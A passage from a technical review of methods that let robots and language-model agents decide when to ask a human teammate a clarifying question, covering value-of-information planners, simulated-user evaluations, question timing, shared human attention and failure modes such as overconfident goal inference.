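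The researchers then ran three trials with a real robot arm, mock ingredients and people from their own research group. The participants said their actions aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise them. When one participant was making a vegetable salad, the robot asked, "Would you use the pan or the bowl to assemble the dish?" The robot could tell from the answer that the dish was a salad, although the participant later marked one of its steps, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake. The robot needed 12–14 seconds of computing time at each step. The trials show that the system can run outside a simulation, but they can't show that its questions help, because they involved only three people and no comparison with a robot that asked nothing.

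### The same price for every question

Unlike BALI's rule, Dong and colleagues' method checks what a question would resolve. At each turn, their agent has a language model write a few questions, calculates the net value of each by looking one step ahead, and asks the best one if its net value is positive. Every question carries the same penalty, regardless of its length or when the agent asks it. The agent asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the number of possible answers small.

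One shortcut weakens the theory behind this. Instead of applying Bayes' rule, the agent adds an imagined answer to the conversation and has the model estimate all the probabilities again. The proof that free information can't hurt assumes that the beliefs after the possible answers average out to the present belief, and the shortcut doesn't ensure that they do. The agent may therefore see value in a useless question or miss the value of a useful one.

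The researchers used four tasks:

- guessing an animal from a list of 100;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients;
- choosing one of three flights for a traveller after seeing five of that traveller's earlier choices;
- buying a product in a simulated web shop from a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt".

Dong and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their best-known comparison combines the animal and diagnosis tasks, with a penalty of 0.01 points per question. The agent scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed-threshold rule, which continues questioning until confidence passes a set level. These totals correspond to ten animal games plus one diagnosis.

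The comparison leaves out a simpler agent that did better. It always asked 20 questions about the animal and 10 about the disease, and it scored 14.40. The penalty per question was so small in this setting that there was little reason to stop asking. When the penalty was 0.05 points per question, the same agent's score fell to 6.00. The best fixed number was then ten questions, which scored 8.30, while the value-based agent scored 9.07. The value-based agent's main advantage is that nobody has to find the right number of questions again whenever the penalty changes.

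The claim of 18 out of 20 also counts near misses as matches. In the paper's tables, a simpler rule scored higher in five settings, three of them by small margins. The other two settings had the highest penalties for asking, and the agent asked too many questions in them. How well the agent responds to the penalty depends on the language model. When the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the agent asked half as many questions about animals with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 3% fewer with GPT-4.1.

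The method works best on the flight task, where the agent using GPT-4.1 asked 1.5 questions on average and earned the same reward as a fixed rule that asked four. It is weakest on the diagnosis task, where the models' stated probabilities matched their actual accuracy less well than in the animal game. The agent most needs good probabilities in the diagnosis task, because a mistake there loses ten times as many points.

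### Acting first and being corrected

Neither system considers that people can object. An assistant that misunderstands a request can often act on its best guess, hear that it was wrong and try again. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this option into REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which compares two totals:

- V_ask: the expected reward after hearing the answer, minus the price of the question and of the answer;
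- V_act: the expected reward of acting now, plus the expected reward of acting again after a correction, minus the price of the correction.

REVOIR asks if V_ask is higher than V_act, and otherwise it acts.

Suppose an assistant is 60% sure what a user means. Getting it right is worth 1, getting it wrong is worth 0, and a question costs 0.1 and removes all doubt. If the assistant has only one attempt, asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and acting is worth 0.6, so it should ask. If the user can correct it at a price of 0.1, acting is worth

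0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96,

so it should act. The question costs 0.1 every time, while the correction costs 0.1 only in the 40% of cases where the guess was wrong. Asking becomes the better choice again once a correction costs more than 0.25.

The fetcher that picks up the wrong tool and has to go back is in the same position, but its correction takes 10 steps, so a one-step question is worthwhile. If a mistake can't be undone, there is no second attempt to add to V_act, and the assistant again compares asking with making a single guess.

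Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the term "value of information" differently from most authors. They mean the whole expected reward after the answer, without subtracting the reward the assistant could expect if it didn't ask. In the example with one attempt, the question has a value of 1 in their sense and 0.4 in the usual one. A useless question would have a value of 0.6 in their sense, because the assistant would still be right 60% of the time after hearing the answer. This doesn't change any decisions, because the subtraction is made when V_ask is compared with V_act, but their values can't be compared directly with those of Dong and colleagues.

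### A price per word

REVOIR penalizes long messages. The user sets one word limit for the assistant's messages and another for their own replies. A message within its limit has no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly and reaches 1 at twice the limit. If the limit for the user's replies is 50 words, a 75-word reply has a penalty of 0.5.

This measures reading and typing well, but it leaves out the annoyance of being interrupted. Ten short questions in a row carry no penalty, while the penalty for one question that needs a long explanation may exceed the value of a right answer. BALI, by contrast, discourages questions in quick succession, but penalizes "Pan or bowl?" as much as a request to describe the whole recipe. The two penalties could be added together, since one depends on the message and the other on the time since the last question. Neither accounts for what the person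 is doing when the question arrives.

### Results on ambiguous questions

The first test used questions with several possible meanings, such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has a different answer for each version of the film. A language model played the user, who had one meaning in mind, and another model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The test was run both with the assistant's first answer as final and with the user allowed to correct the assistant up to five times.

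The comparison with REIGN isolates the value of information. REIGN is a variant that differs only in that it is designed to reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning instead of improving the answer. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, at the lowest and highest word limits.

| Assistant | First answer final: questions | Correctness | Corrections allowed: questions plus corrections | Correctness |
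|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, lowest limits | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, highest limits | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, lowest limits | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, highest limits | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |

The same model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it was given the right answer and only had to rephrase it. Two questions from REVOIR therefore closed about a third of the gap between these scores.

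REVOIR and REIGN differ little in correctness but a lot in effort. When more words were allowed, REIGN kept asking questions because some uncertainty always remained, but its answers hardly improved. Allowing corrections led REVOIR to ask fewer questions and, at all but the lowest limits, to make fewer demands on the user in total. It led REIGN to make more demands at every limit, because the prospect of a later correction does not reduce its current uncertainty.

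One assistant was more accurate than REVOIR when the first answer was final, scoring 0.564. At each turn, it generated 20 candidate responses, used a vote among them to decide whether to ask or answer, and then picked the best one. It asked 5.6 questions on average and processed more than three times as much text as any version of REVOIR.

Sometimes the best policy was to cover several meanings in one answer. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, immediate answers beat every method that asked questions, because the model listed the actors from four versions of the film and the scoring didn't penalise length. This works when extra material is easy to skip, but not for a fetcher that can carry only one tool.

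### Do models that reason more ask better?

Having a model reason longer before it replies does not appear to replace these methods. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues told GPT-5.4-mini, which has five reasoning settings, that it could ask questions and let it decide whether to do so. Above the "low" setting it asked very few, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers conclude that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the question.

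Newer models may ask more, but they don't reliably ask about what matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which only a simulated operator knew some of the facts. Some of those facts changed the best plan. Others sounded just as important but made no difference, such as an early return time for a van that would be back by then anyway. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked roughly eight questions per task, but its first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks. On a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is an impossible one, it averaged 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it had all the facts from the start.

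The three models that asked regularly obtained 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the look-alikes that did not. This slight preference for facts that mattered disappeared on the largest problems. The models could solve most of the problems once they had the facts, so they lacked a way to work out which missing facts could change the solution. REVOIR and the agent by Dong and colleagues calculate this explicitly.

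### Household preferences

In REVOIR's second test, an assistant made breakfast in a simulated household for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfied. All the assistants used Llama-3.1-70B.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
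| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 43–44% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR without example profiles | 50–52% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 56–59% | about 2 |
| Knows all the preferences | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for the fine-tuned assistant, and asked a fifth as many questions. Its prompt included profiles of users' preferences. The 59% is for users whose own profile was in the prompt, which makes the task considerably easier, so the 56% for new users is the fairer figure. Without any profiles, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, which is still more than the fine-tuned assistant and the same as the assistant that asked 22 questions.

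Much of this improvement came from how REVOIR represents its belief. In one version, the language model proposed six complete sets of preferences and weighed them against each other. In the other, REVOIR kept a separate probability for each preference. Without example profiles, the version with complete sets satisfied 33–36%, about the same as a model that reasoned step by step and chose when to ask. The version with separate probabilities satisfied 49–52%. Ten yes-or-no preferences can combine in 1,024 ways, so six complete sets are unlikely to include the right one, and a good rule for choosing questions then helps little. Ten separate probabilities cover every combination.

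REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask at any point. This put REVOIR at a disadvantage, and it means the experiment can't show when to ask during a task. The penalty of 0.0005 per question was too low to discourage many questions.

### What simulated users leave unproved

Apart from the three cooking trials, all the results for BALI and REVOIR come from simulated users, who behave better than people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed for this by simulating an inattentive user, who brushed off a fifth of the requests for clarification with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR didn't account for such replies, but it still gave the most correct answers in three of the four comparisons and came within 0.004 of REIGN in the fourth, while asking about half as many questions. REVOIR and REIGN held up even when the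 user brushed off most requests, while simpler assistants got worse.

This is a fairly mild test, because a brush-off only wastes a turn. A user who misunderstands the question and confidently gives a wrong answer is more dangerous. When the worker misheard the fetcher's question 30% of the time, asking was worse than guessing, and the REVOIR experiments included no users like that.

The correction option depends even more on the user. Nine people read conversations from the experiment and judged whether they would have accepted the assistant's last answer. They agreed with 64 of the simulated user's 71 acceptances, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six cases, a person would have accepted an answer that conflicted with what the user was supposed to mean. An assistant that relies on users to correct it may therefore leave some of its mistakes uncorrected.

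People who do object may not explain what was wrong. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions and gave them notes on the facts that the planning model lacked. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated operator.

A difference of this size can change whether the assistant should ask or act. In the example of the assistant that is 60% sure, suppose that a share f of corrections give no explanation and leave the assistant unable to do any better. Acting is then worth 0.96 − 0.4f, while asking is still worth 0.9, so the assistant should act if f is below 15% and ask if it is above. Acting is worth 0.93 when f is 7%, but only 0.79 when f is 43%. This calculation exaggerates the harm a little, since even a bare "no" rules out the first guess, but an assistant tuned on simulated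 users could easily learn to ask too little.

Other studies have also found simulated users too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks with the same service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who tended to volunteer more details and complain less. An agent doesn't need to ask for a fact the user has already volunteered, so such simulations can make an agent that is bad at asking questions look good.

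Simulated users don't always bias results in the same direction. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the model's first plan was impossible to carry out in 33% of sessions with people and 49% with the standard simulated operator. People were therefore easier to plan for at the start, although the model had more trouble learning from them after a mistake. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made an agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

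Comparisons between two assistants with the same simulated user are probably more reliable than absolute scores, so REVOIR's lead over REIGN in the number of questions is more believable than the exact share of preferences it would satisfy in a real kitchen. Comparisons that involve corrections are the exception, because they depend on how people object. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the broad comparison with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. For an assistant that chooses between asking and acting, that smaller set should include cases where its first guess is wrong.

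## Timing questions when the teammate is busy

The methods so far assume that the teammate answers as soon as the learner asks. But a physician in the middle of a procedure may not reply for several minutes, and other robots may be waiting for the same physician. This affects whether and when the learner should ask.

### Asking before the answer is needed

In the tool fetching domain, the fetcher loses nothing by walking to the toolbox before it asks, because the worker always answers at once. If answers are slow, the fetcher should ask sooner. In the corridor with three rooms at the far end, the robot can pick up a tool on step 6, but the physician's route doesn't reveal the room until step 10. Suppose the physician has a 50% chance of being free to answer on any given step, and both keep walking in the meantime. A robot that asks on step 6 loses 1.94 steps on average. One that asks on step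 1 loses only 0.06, because the physician has a 97% chance of answering before the robot reaches the toolbox. The robot now needs the answer by the start of the zone of querying, so it has to ask before then.

The drawback is that some early questions turn out to be unnecessary. If the physician's route reveals the room before they answer, the robot should withdraw the question.

### How late an answer can come

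*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* tests how useful a late answer is. The researchers removed information from the instructions for 84 software-agent tasks. The missing information could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint or some background. A simulated user then supplied it after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions it had needed with full instructions. The agents could not ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that something was missing.

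The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Task and missing information | Full instructions | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools: goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Using software tools: input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Repairing code: goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
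| Repairing code: input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Office work: goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Office work: input | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

The finding that goals need clarifying in the first 10% of a task comes from the first row. Those tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent that produced the wrong kind of file had little time to start again. Asking about missing inputs lost its value more gradually, probably because an agent can find some of them itself. If it doesn't know which table holds the customer records, it can list the tables and look.

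The other tasks don't support a general 10% rule. In code repair, learning the goal at 90% still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. In office work, when the agents learned the goal made no clear difference, but they failed most tasks even with full instructions. The samples are small, with 18 combinations of task and model in the first row and 21 in the third, so differences of a few points mean little.

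Late answers also waste work. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the answer came at the 10% mark to 22% when it came at the 90% mark. Unlike the fetcher on its way to the toolbox, a software agent whose user has left usually gets no clues about the goal, and it keeps building on its guess.

The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that none of the models asks at the best time. However, timing made no clear difference for goals in these tasks, so although the models asked late, the sessions don't show that this did any harm. Newer models have since replaced all three.

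### Searching instead of asking

An agent that can find the answer in old files or emails doesn't have to interrupt anyone. Wang and colleagues include this option in their model of agents that work for one person. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

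q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this is 30% for the first search, 21% after one failure and 4% after four.

Suppose the agent has sent its question, has no other work and finds that the person is unavailable. It should search again if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c,

where η is the price of an answer, w the cost of each period of delay, a the probability that the person is available in a given period, and c the cost of a search. A successful search saves both the price of the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. If η and w are 1 and a is 0.5, a success saves 3. With searches at 0.1 each, the agent should stop after five failures.

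Waiting can also spare the agent the penalty for sending a question. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if that penalty is 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

One might expect an agent with other work to be in less of a hurry to ask, but the opposite can be true. Suppose a single search is enough to show whether the records contain the answer, which they do half the time, and sending a question costs 1. The other values stay the same. The expected total costs are:

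| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The person can answer while the agent does its other work, but searching takes time away from that work. So an agent with other work should ask before it searches, which raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Asking first has only a tiny advantage here, and that advantage depends on the agent being able to withdraw the question if a later search succeeds. But the increase in answers is common. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of human answers under the best plan in at least 88% of the cases examined. A low number of questions is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent is using a person's time well.

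### Two tasks and one answer

Suppose two robots are standing at toolboxes, and both need an answer from the same physician. The physician is available in half of the periods and can answer one question each time. Robot 1 is holding up an operation, so each period of delay costs 4. Robot 2 is restocking a cupboard, so each period costs 1. The first answer takes two periods on average and the second takes four. Leaving out the price of the questions themselves, the expected costs are:

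- robot 1 first: 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 12;
- robot 2 first: 1 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 18.

If each robot had its own physician, the total would be 10, so sharing one adds at least 2. Wang and colleagues call this minimum increase the *pairwise price of shared attention*. When only the person can supply the answers and no other work is left, it equals the smaller delay cost divided by a, which is 1/0.5 = 2 here.

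Sharing can also make a search worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose the penalties are 1.5 for a search, 0.5 for an answer, and 1 for each period of delay. A search succeeds 24% of the time, and the person is available in a quarter of the periods. For an agent on its own, a success saves 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 on average, so the search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its penalty of 1.5. If a second agent is waiting for the same person and can't find its own answer, a success also spares that agent four periods of waiting on average. The search is then worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04 to the team, so the first agent should do it.

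The best order for answering questions can depend on who else is waiting. In an example from the paper, the person is always available but answers only one question per period. Task A carries a penalty of 4 per period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Task B carries a penalty of 1 per period, and its chance is 10%. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A while B's agent searches, for a total penalty of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. Suppose there is also a task C, which carries a penalty of 0.5 per period and can't be solved by searching. Answering B first is then better, at 7.36 compared with 7.65, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. No priority score calculated for each task separately can give the best order in both cases.

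Such reversals are rare. In 2.0% of 3,942 random groups of three tasks, the third task changed which of the other two should come first, and in 0.8% of the groups it changed the best decision.

Wang and colleagues built a planner that adds the cost of each task on its own to pairwise terms for the tasks, then chooses the step with the lowest expected total. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its costs averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible, compared with 1.24% for the same planner without the pairwise terms, 31% for always asking, and 43% for searching once before asking. Most of the gain over these last two simple rules therefore came from evaluating each task properly, without coordination between agents. Coordination matters more when many tasks share one person. The pairwise terms reduced costs by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

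The researchers also tested the planner with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that chose suppliers for a scripted manager, four purchases at a time. The agents made no mistakes, so the policies differed only in when they searched or asked. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, using the pairwise prices saved 11.2% on average. The saving varied widely across only ten groups of tasks, but the model predicts a similar 9.4%. When the manager was always available, using the prices made little or no difference.

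The model leaves out the option of acting on a guess and being corrected, which REVOIR found useful. It also assumes that the person's availability is independent from one period to the next. People often answer several questions in one sitting, so it would make sense to have the questions ready when they do. The planner also needs a good estimate of how often the person is available. With this estimate set 0.2 too low, it did slightly worse than the version without pairwise prices.

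### Telling the person instead of asking

A robot working beside a busy person can sometimes avoid a question by announcing its own plan. In the kitchen experiment by Unhelkar and colleagues, the robot and the person couldn't use the same station at the same time. Besides asking or staying silent, the robot could announce where it was going or request that the person make the next sandwich at a particular station. An announcement doesn't need a reply, and the planner modeled the person as likely to avoid the station the robot named.

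Every message carried a penalty, which was highest just after the previous message:

penalty = 15^(1 − t/3),

where t is the number of seconds since that message. The penalty starts at 15, drops to 3.9 after 1.5 seconds and stays at 1 from the third second onwards. BALI's price for a question falls in a straight line, while this one falls fastest at the start.

The robot planned its movements and messages together, using a POMDP with about 31 million states in which the hidden part was the person's next station. It had 0.3 seconds for each decision. The researchers trained the model of the person's movements on 12 recordings of three people who worked without messages. They had no data on how people respond to messages, so they wrote the model of those responses by hand.

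The rule-based robot in the comparison asked a question when every station had a probability below 35%. It announced each new activity, and it made a request if it expected a clash while the person was at the pantry. After each message, it stayed silent for three seconds. Each participant did the task twice with each of the three robots, including the silent one.

| | Team reward | Messages per task |
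|---|---|---|
| Planned messages | −236.4 | 5.4 |
| Silent | −292.2 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | −312.2 | 4.4 |

The planner's advantage in reward over both alternatives was statistically significant. The planner sent more messages than the rule-based robot, so its higher reward didn't come from interrupting less. The reward covers time and collisions but not the penalties for messages, which would add only about 5 if the robot always waited three seconds between messages. The differences in completion time reported earlier were not significant (p = 0.11), nor were the differences in participants' ratings of the robots.

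### Asking other agents through a trained gate

When several agents work on the same task, one may already know what another needs, so they don't have to interrupt a person. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), three language-model agents attempt the same task in separate copies of an environment and can question one another. They ask about facts and findings, not goals, because they already share a goal.

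Each request states what the agent needs to know, what it already knows and which decision depends on the answer. A small language model, called the gate, reads the request and the agent's own context, then approves or refuses the request. After an approval, a text search finds the agent with the most relevant records, and a language model writes an answer from them. Answering takes computing power but doesn't interrupt the other agent's work.

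To train the gate, the researchers restored the team to the moment of a request and let it finish the task, once with the request approved and once with it refused. They repeated this 5 to 20 times per request and averaged the difference in the team's result. The gate learned to approve requests that improved the result, or that left it unchanged and saved computation. This method estimates an answer's value from what the agents went on to do with it, including any later questions they asked, which one-step lookahead ignores.

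The table shows the results with the larger of two models. Computation is relative to agents that can't ask questions.

| | App tasks completed | Computation | Successful purchases | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 53.9% | 1.00 | 42.5% | 1.00 |
| All requests approved | 56.7% | 1.13 | 44.0% | 0.98 |
| Untrained gate | 57.5% | 1.11 | 45.0% | 1.00 |
| Trained gate | 62.8% | 1.09 | 45.5% | 0.92 |

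In the app tasks, allowing questions added 2.8 percentage points, and using the trained gate to refuse some of them added another 6.1. The benefit was much smaller in the shopping tasks, where the trained gate beat the untrained one by only half a point. With the smaller model, storing selected findings in a shared memory worked slightly better on the app tasks than asking questions (31.4% against 31.1%). With nine agents instead of three, questions raised the share of app tasks completed from 55.8% to 62.5% but lowered the share of successful purchases from 46.0% to 44.5%.

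The gate has to be trained on the whole team's result. When the researchers trained it on only the asking agent's result, purchases succeeded 42.5% of the time, no more often than without questions.

A gate that decides when to question a busy physician would need different training from the one in *Ask on Demand*. *Ask on Demand* approves a request if the answer improves the result at all, and considers computation only to break ties. This is reasonable when answers come from stored records, but with a physician the designer should first subtract a penalty for the interruption from the improvement. The method also has to replay the same moment many times, with and without the question, which is only possible with a simulated physician. Errors in the simulation would therefore affect what the gate learns.

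## How a querying agent fails and how to test it

A querying agent relies on a model of how its teammate acts and answers, a list of possible goals, and a penalty for each question. An error in any of these can make it ask badly, and the kind of mistake it makes often shows which one to correct.

### The agent is certain and wrong

The fetcher built by Macke and colleagues assigns zero probability to a goal once its teammate takes one step off the shortest routes to it, so a single slip or detour permanently rules out the true goal. The fetcher also stops asking questions once only one goal is left, because it is then certain and questions have no value to it.

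In the earlier example, a physician bound for room A first goes west for coffee, and the robot becomes certain of room C after one step. When the physician turns back east, the robot rules out C as well. Every room now has probability zero, and the robot can't rescale its belief because that would mean dividing by zero.

The remedy is to allow for mistakes. Suriadinata, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning about Human Behavior in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, used a fetcher that multiplies the goal's probability by 0.05 instead of zero. This roughly assumes that the worker takes one wrong step in 20. With this factor, the belief recovers:

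| Physician's steps so far | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| West | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| West, east | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| West, east, east | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Each wrong step takes one right step to cancel, and one more right step puts A and B ahead. If the rooms start equally likely, a smaller factor doesn't slow this down, because the leading rooms are always those with the fewest wrong steps against them.

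The factor does affect how sure the robot is in the meantime, and therefore whether it asks. Suppose each room needs a different tool, a wrong tool wastes 10 steps, and asking "What is your goal?" takes one step. After the step west, a robot with a factor of 0.05 is 91% sure of C. It expects to lose only 0.9 steps by guessing, so it doesn't ask. With a factor of 0.2, it is 71% sure and expects to lose 2.9 steps, so it asks.

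Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022) proposed a more detailed model, called quantal response, in *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's utility and λ measures how consistently the person picks the best action. At λ = 0, the person acts at random. If utility is minus the number of steps left, a step in the wrong direction has a utility 2 lower than the best action. At λ = 1.5, its weight relative to the best action is e^(−3), or 0.05, the same as the factor above. Standing still has a utility only 1 lower and gets a weight of 0.22, so a pause is weaker evidence against a goal than a step in the wrong direction.

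### How people walk when they play the worker

Suriadinata and colleagues recruited 45 people online to play the worker in 16 small layouts, in random order. The fetcher watched and never asked questions. One group of 15 read only about their own task. A second group also learned that the fetcher had to infer their goal, and that the top 10% of players by number of steps would get a bonus. The third group got the same information and was explicitly told to reveal their goal in as few moves as possible.

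In 14 of the layouts, at least one shortest route also revealed the goal as early as possible, which the researchers call acting *legibly*. Those layouts produced 630 runs:

| | Legible | Not legible |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 151 | 389 |
| Longer route | 11 | 79 |

People took a shortest route in 86% of these runs and a legible one in 26%. Suriadinata and colleagues' own counts therefore contradict their conclusion that people usually don't take the shortest route. Their statistical tests compared the average route with that of a worker who never makes a mistake, so a few detours were enough to produce a significant difference.

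In 90 of the 630 runs, or one in seven, the participant took at least one unnecessary step. In those runs, a fetcher that sets the probabilities of goals to zero would probably have ruled out the true goal.

The third group was significantly more likely than the first to act legibly, but the second group was not. So knowing that the fetcher had to infer the goal, with a bonus for short routes, was not enough to make people signal it. In the two remaining layouts, where the clearest route could be longer than the shortest, people took the shortest. A designer can expect most people to walk efficiently, but not to make their goal obvious.

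Hanina and colleagues reanalysed all 720 runs square by square and found that people always or nearly always chose a best action in about 60% of the 399 squares they visited. In about 10%, they almost never did, but most of those squares were visited only once. The researchers fitted a separate λ for each square. With so few visits, one value for the whole grid would probably be more reliable.

### The agent asks and gains nothing

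If an agent asks often but its results don't improve, its teammate's answers may be less reliable than it assumes. In the earlier toolbox example, station c has a probability of 0.2 and is the only one that needs tool 2. A wrong tool wastes 10 steps, so a reliable answer to "Is it c?" is worth 2 steps.

Now suppose 20% of the answers are wrong.

- The worker says yes with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Half of these answers are true, so either tool loses 5 steps on average.
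- The worker says no with probability 0.68. The probability of c is then 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.06, so tool 1 loses 0.59 steps.

The average loss is 0.32 × 5 + 0.68 × 0.59 = 2 steps, the same as without asking, so the answer doesn't help and asking wastes a step. With two tools to choose from, this happens once the error rate reaches the probability that the fetcher's first choice is wrong. A fetcher that is already 95% sure therefore needs answers that are wrong less than 5% of the time.

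Asking again after a yes helps if the errors are independent. The second answer cuts the expected loss from 5 steps to 2, which saves 3 steps in 32% of episodes, or 0.96 on average. But this plan asks 1.32 questions on average, so if each question takes one step, the plan still uses more steps than it saves. If a wrong tool wasted 20 steps, the plan would save 1.92 steps and be worthwhile, although the first answer alone would still save nothing.

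Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, included unreliable answers in a similar decision. Their simulated robot arm has just failed at a task and can either carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask a person for the cause. The person, a script, gives the right cause 80% of the time, a vague reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

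- acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p;
- asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

The robot should ask when p is below 0.59. With perfect answers, asking would always cost 4 and the threshold would be 0.70.

An answer can also be true and still mislead a learner that misunderstands it. Pathak and Krishna tested this by using everyday descriptions, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", in place of replies that used the robot's own list of causes. The share of correct diagnoses after asking fell from 79% to 54% for one vision-language model and from 77% to 48% for another, while two other models stayed about as accurate. A designer who measures reliability with replies worded to match the robot's list may therefore overestimate how much asking helps.

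### The true goal is not on the list

Truthful answers can even make an agent certain of the wrong goal. Suppose the fetcher knows of three stations, but the worker is going to a fourth. The fetcher asks "Is it station 1?" and "Is it station 2?", hears "no" both times and concludes that the worker must be going to station 3.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) explain the underlying fault, which is that the usual methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep it further away from them. If the robot's possible objectives don't include distance from the person, it may change some other objective instead. They propose that the robot learn less from a correction that has little to do with any of its possible objectives.

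In tool fetching, the designer can reserve some probability for "none of these". Suppose this option starts at 0.1 and each of the three stations at 0.3. If the worker says no to stations 1 and 2, station 3 rises to 0.75 and "none of these" to 0.25. If a wrong tool wastes 10 steps, fetching the tool for station 3 wastes 2.5 steps on average, so the fetcher has a reason to ask "What is your goal?" An open question is useful because the worker can name a station that the fetcher hadn't considered.

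By watching, the fetcher can also notice that a worker's goal may be missing from its hypotheses. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes a measure called situational confidence, which is low when no hypothesis explains the person's behaviour well. The fetcher could use a simple version of this by counting wrong steps. If workers take a wrong step 5% of the time, the chance of four or more in ten steps is about 0.1%. If even the best-fitting station leaves a worker with four or more wrong steps in ten, the worker is probably going somewhere else.

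The same paper notes that a very flexible list may always contain something that fits, so the warning never comes. It also notes that low confidence may mean the model of the person is wrong, which the measure can't distinguish from a missing goal. An open question often could distinguish them. If the worker names a station on the list, the goal wasn't missing, and the fetcher's model of how the worker walks needs correcting.

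### The goal changes after the answer

A reliable answer can cause the same problem as the rule that sets probabilities to zero. Once the worker confirms station 1, the fetcher gives every other station probability zero. If the worker then switches to station 2, no later step can change the fetcher's belief.

The fetcher can allow for this by assuming a small chance of a switch at each step. Suppose there are only two stations, the chance of a switch is 2%, and a wrong step again multiplies a station's probability by 0.05. One step that fits only station 2 raises that station's probability from 0 to 0.29, and a second raises it to 0.89. The best time to ask again is after the first step, when a guess would lose 2.9 steps on average. But a single stray step by a worker who hasn't switched also triggers a question.

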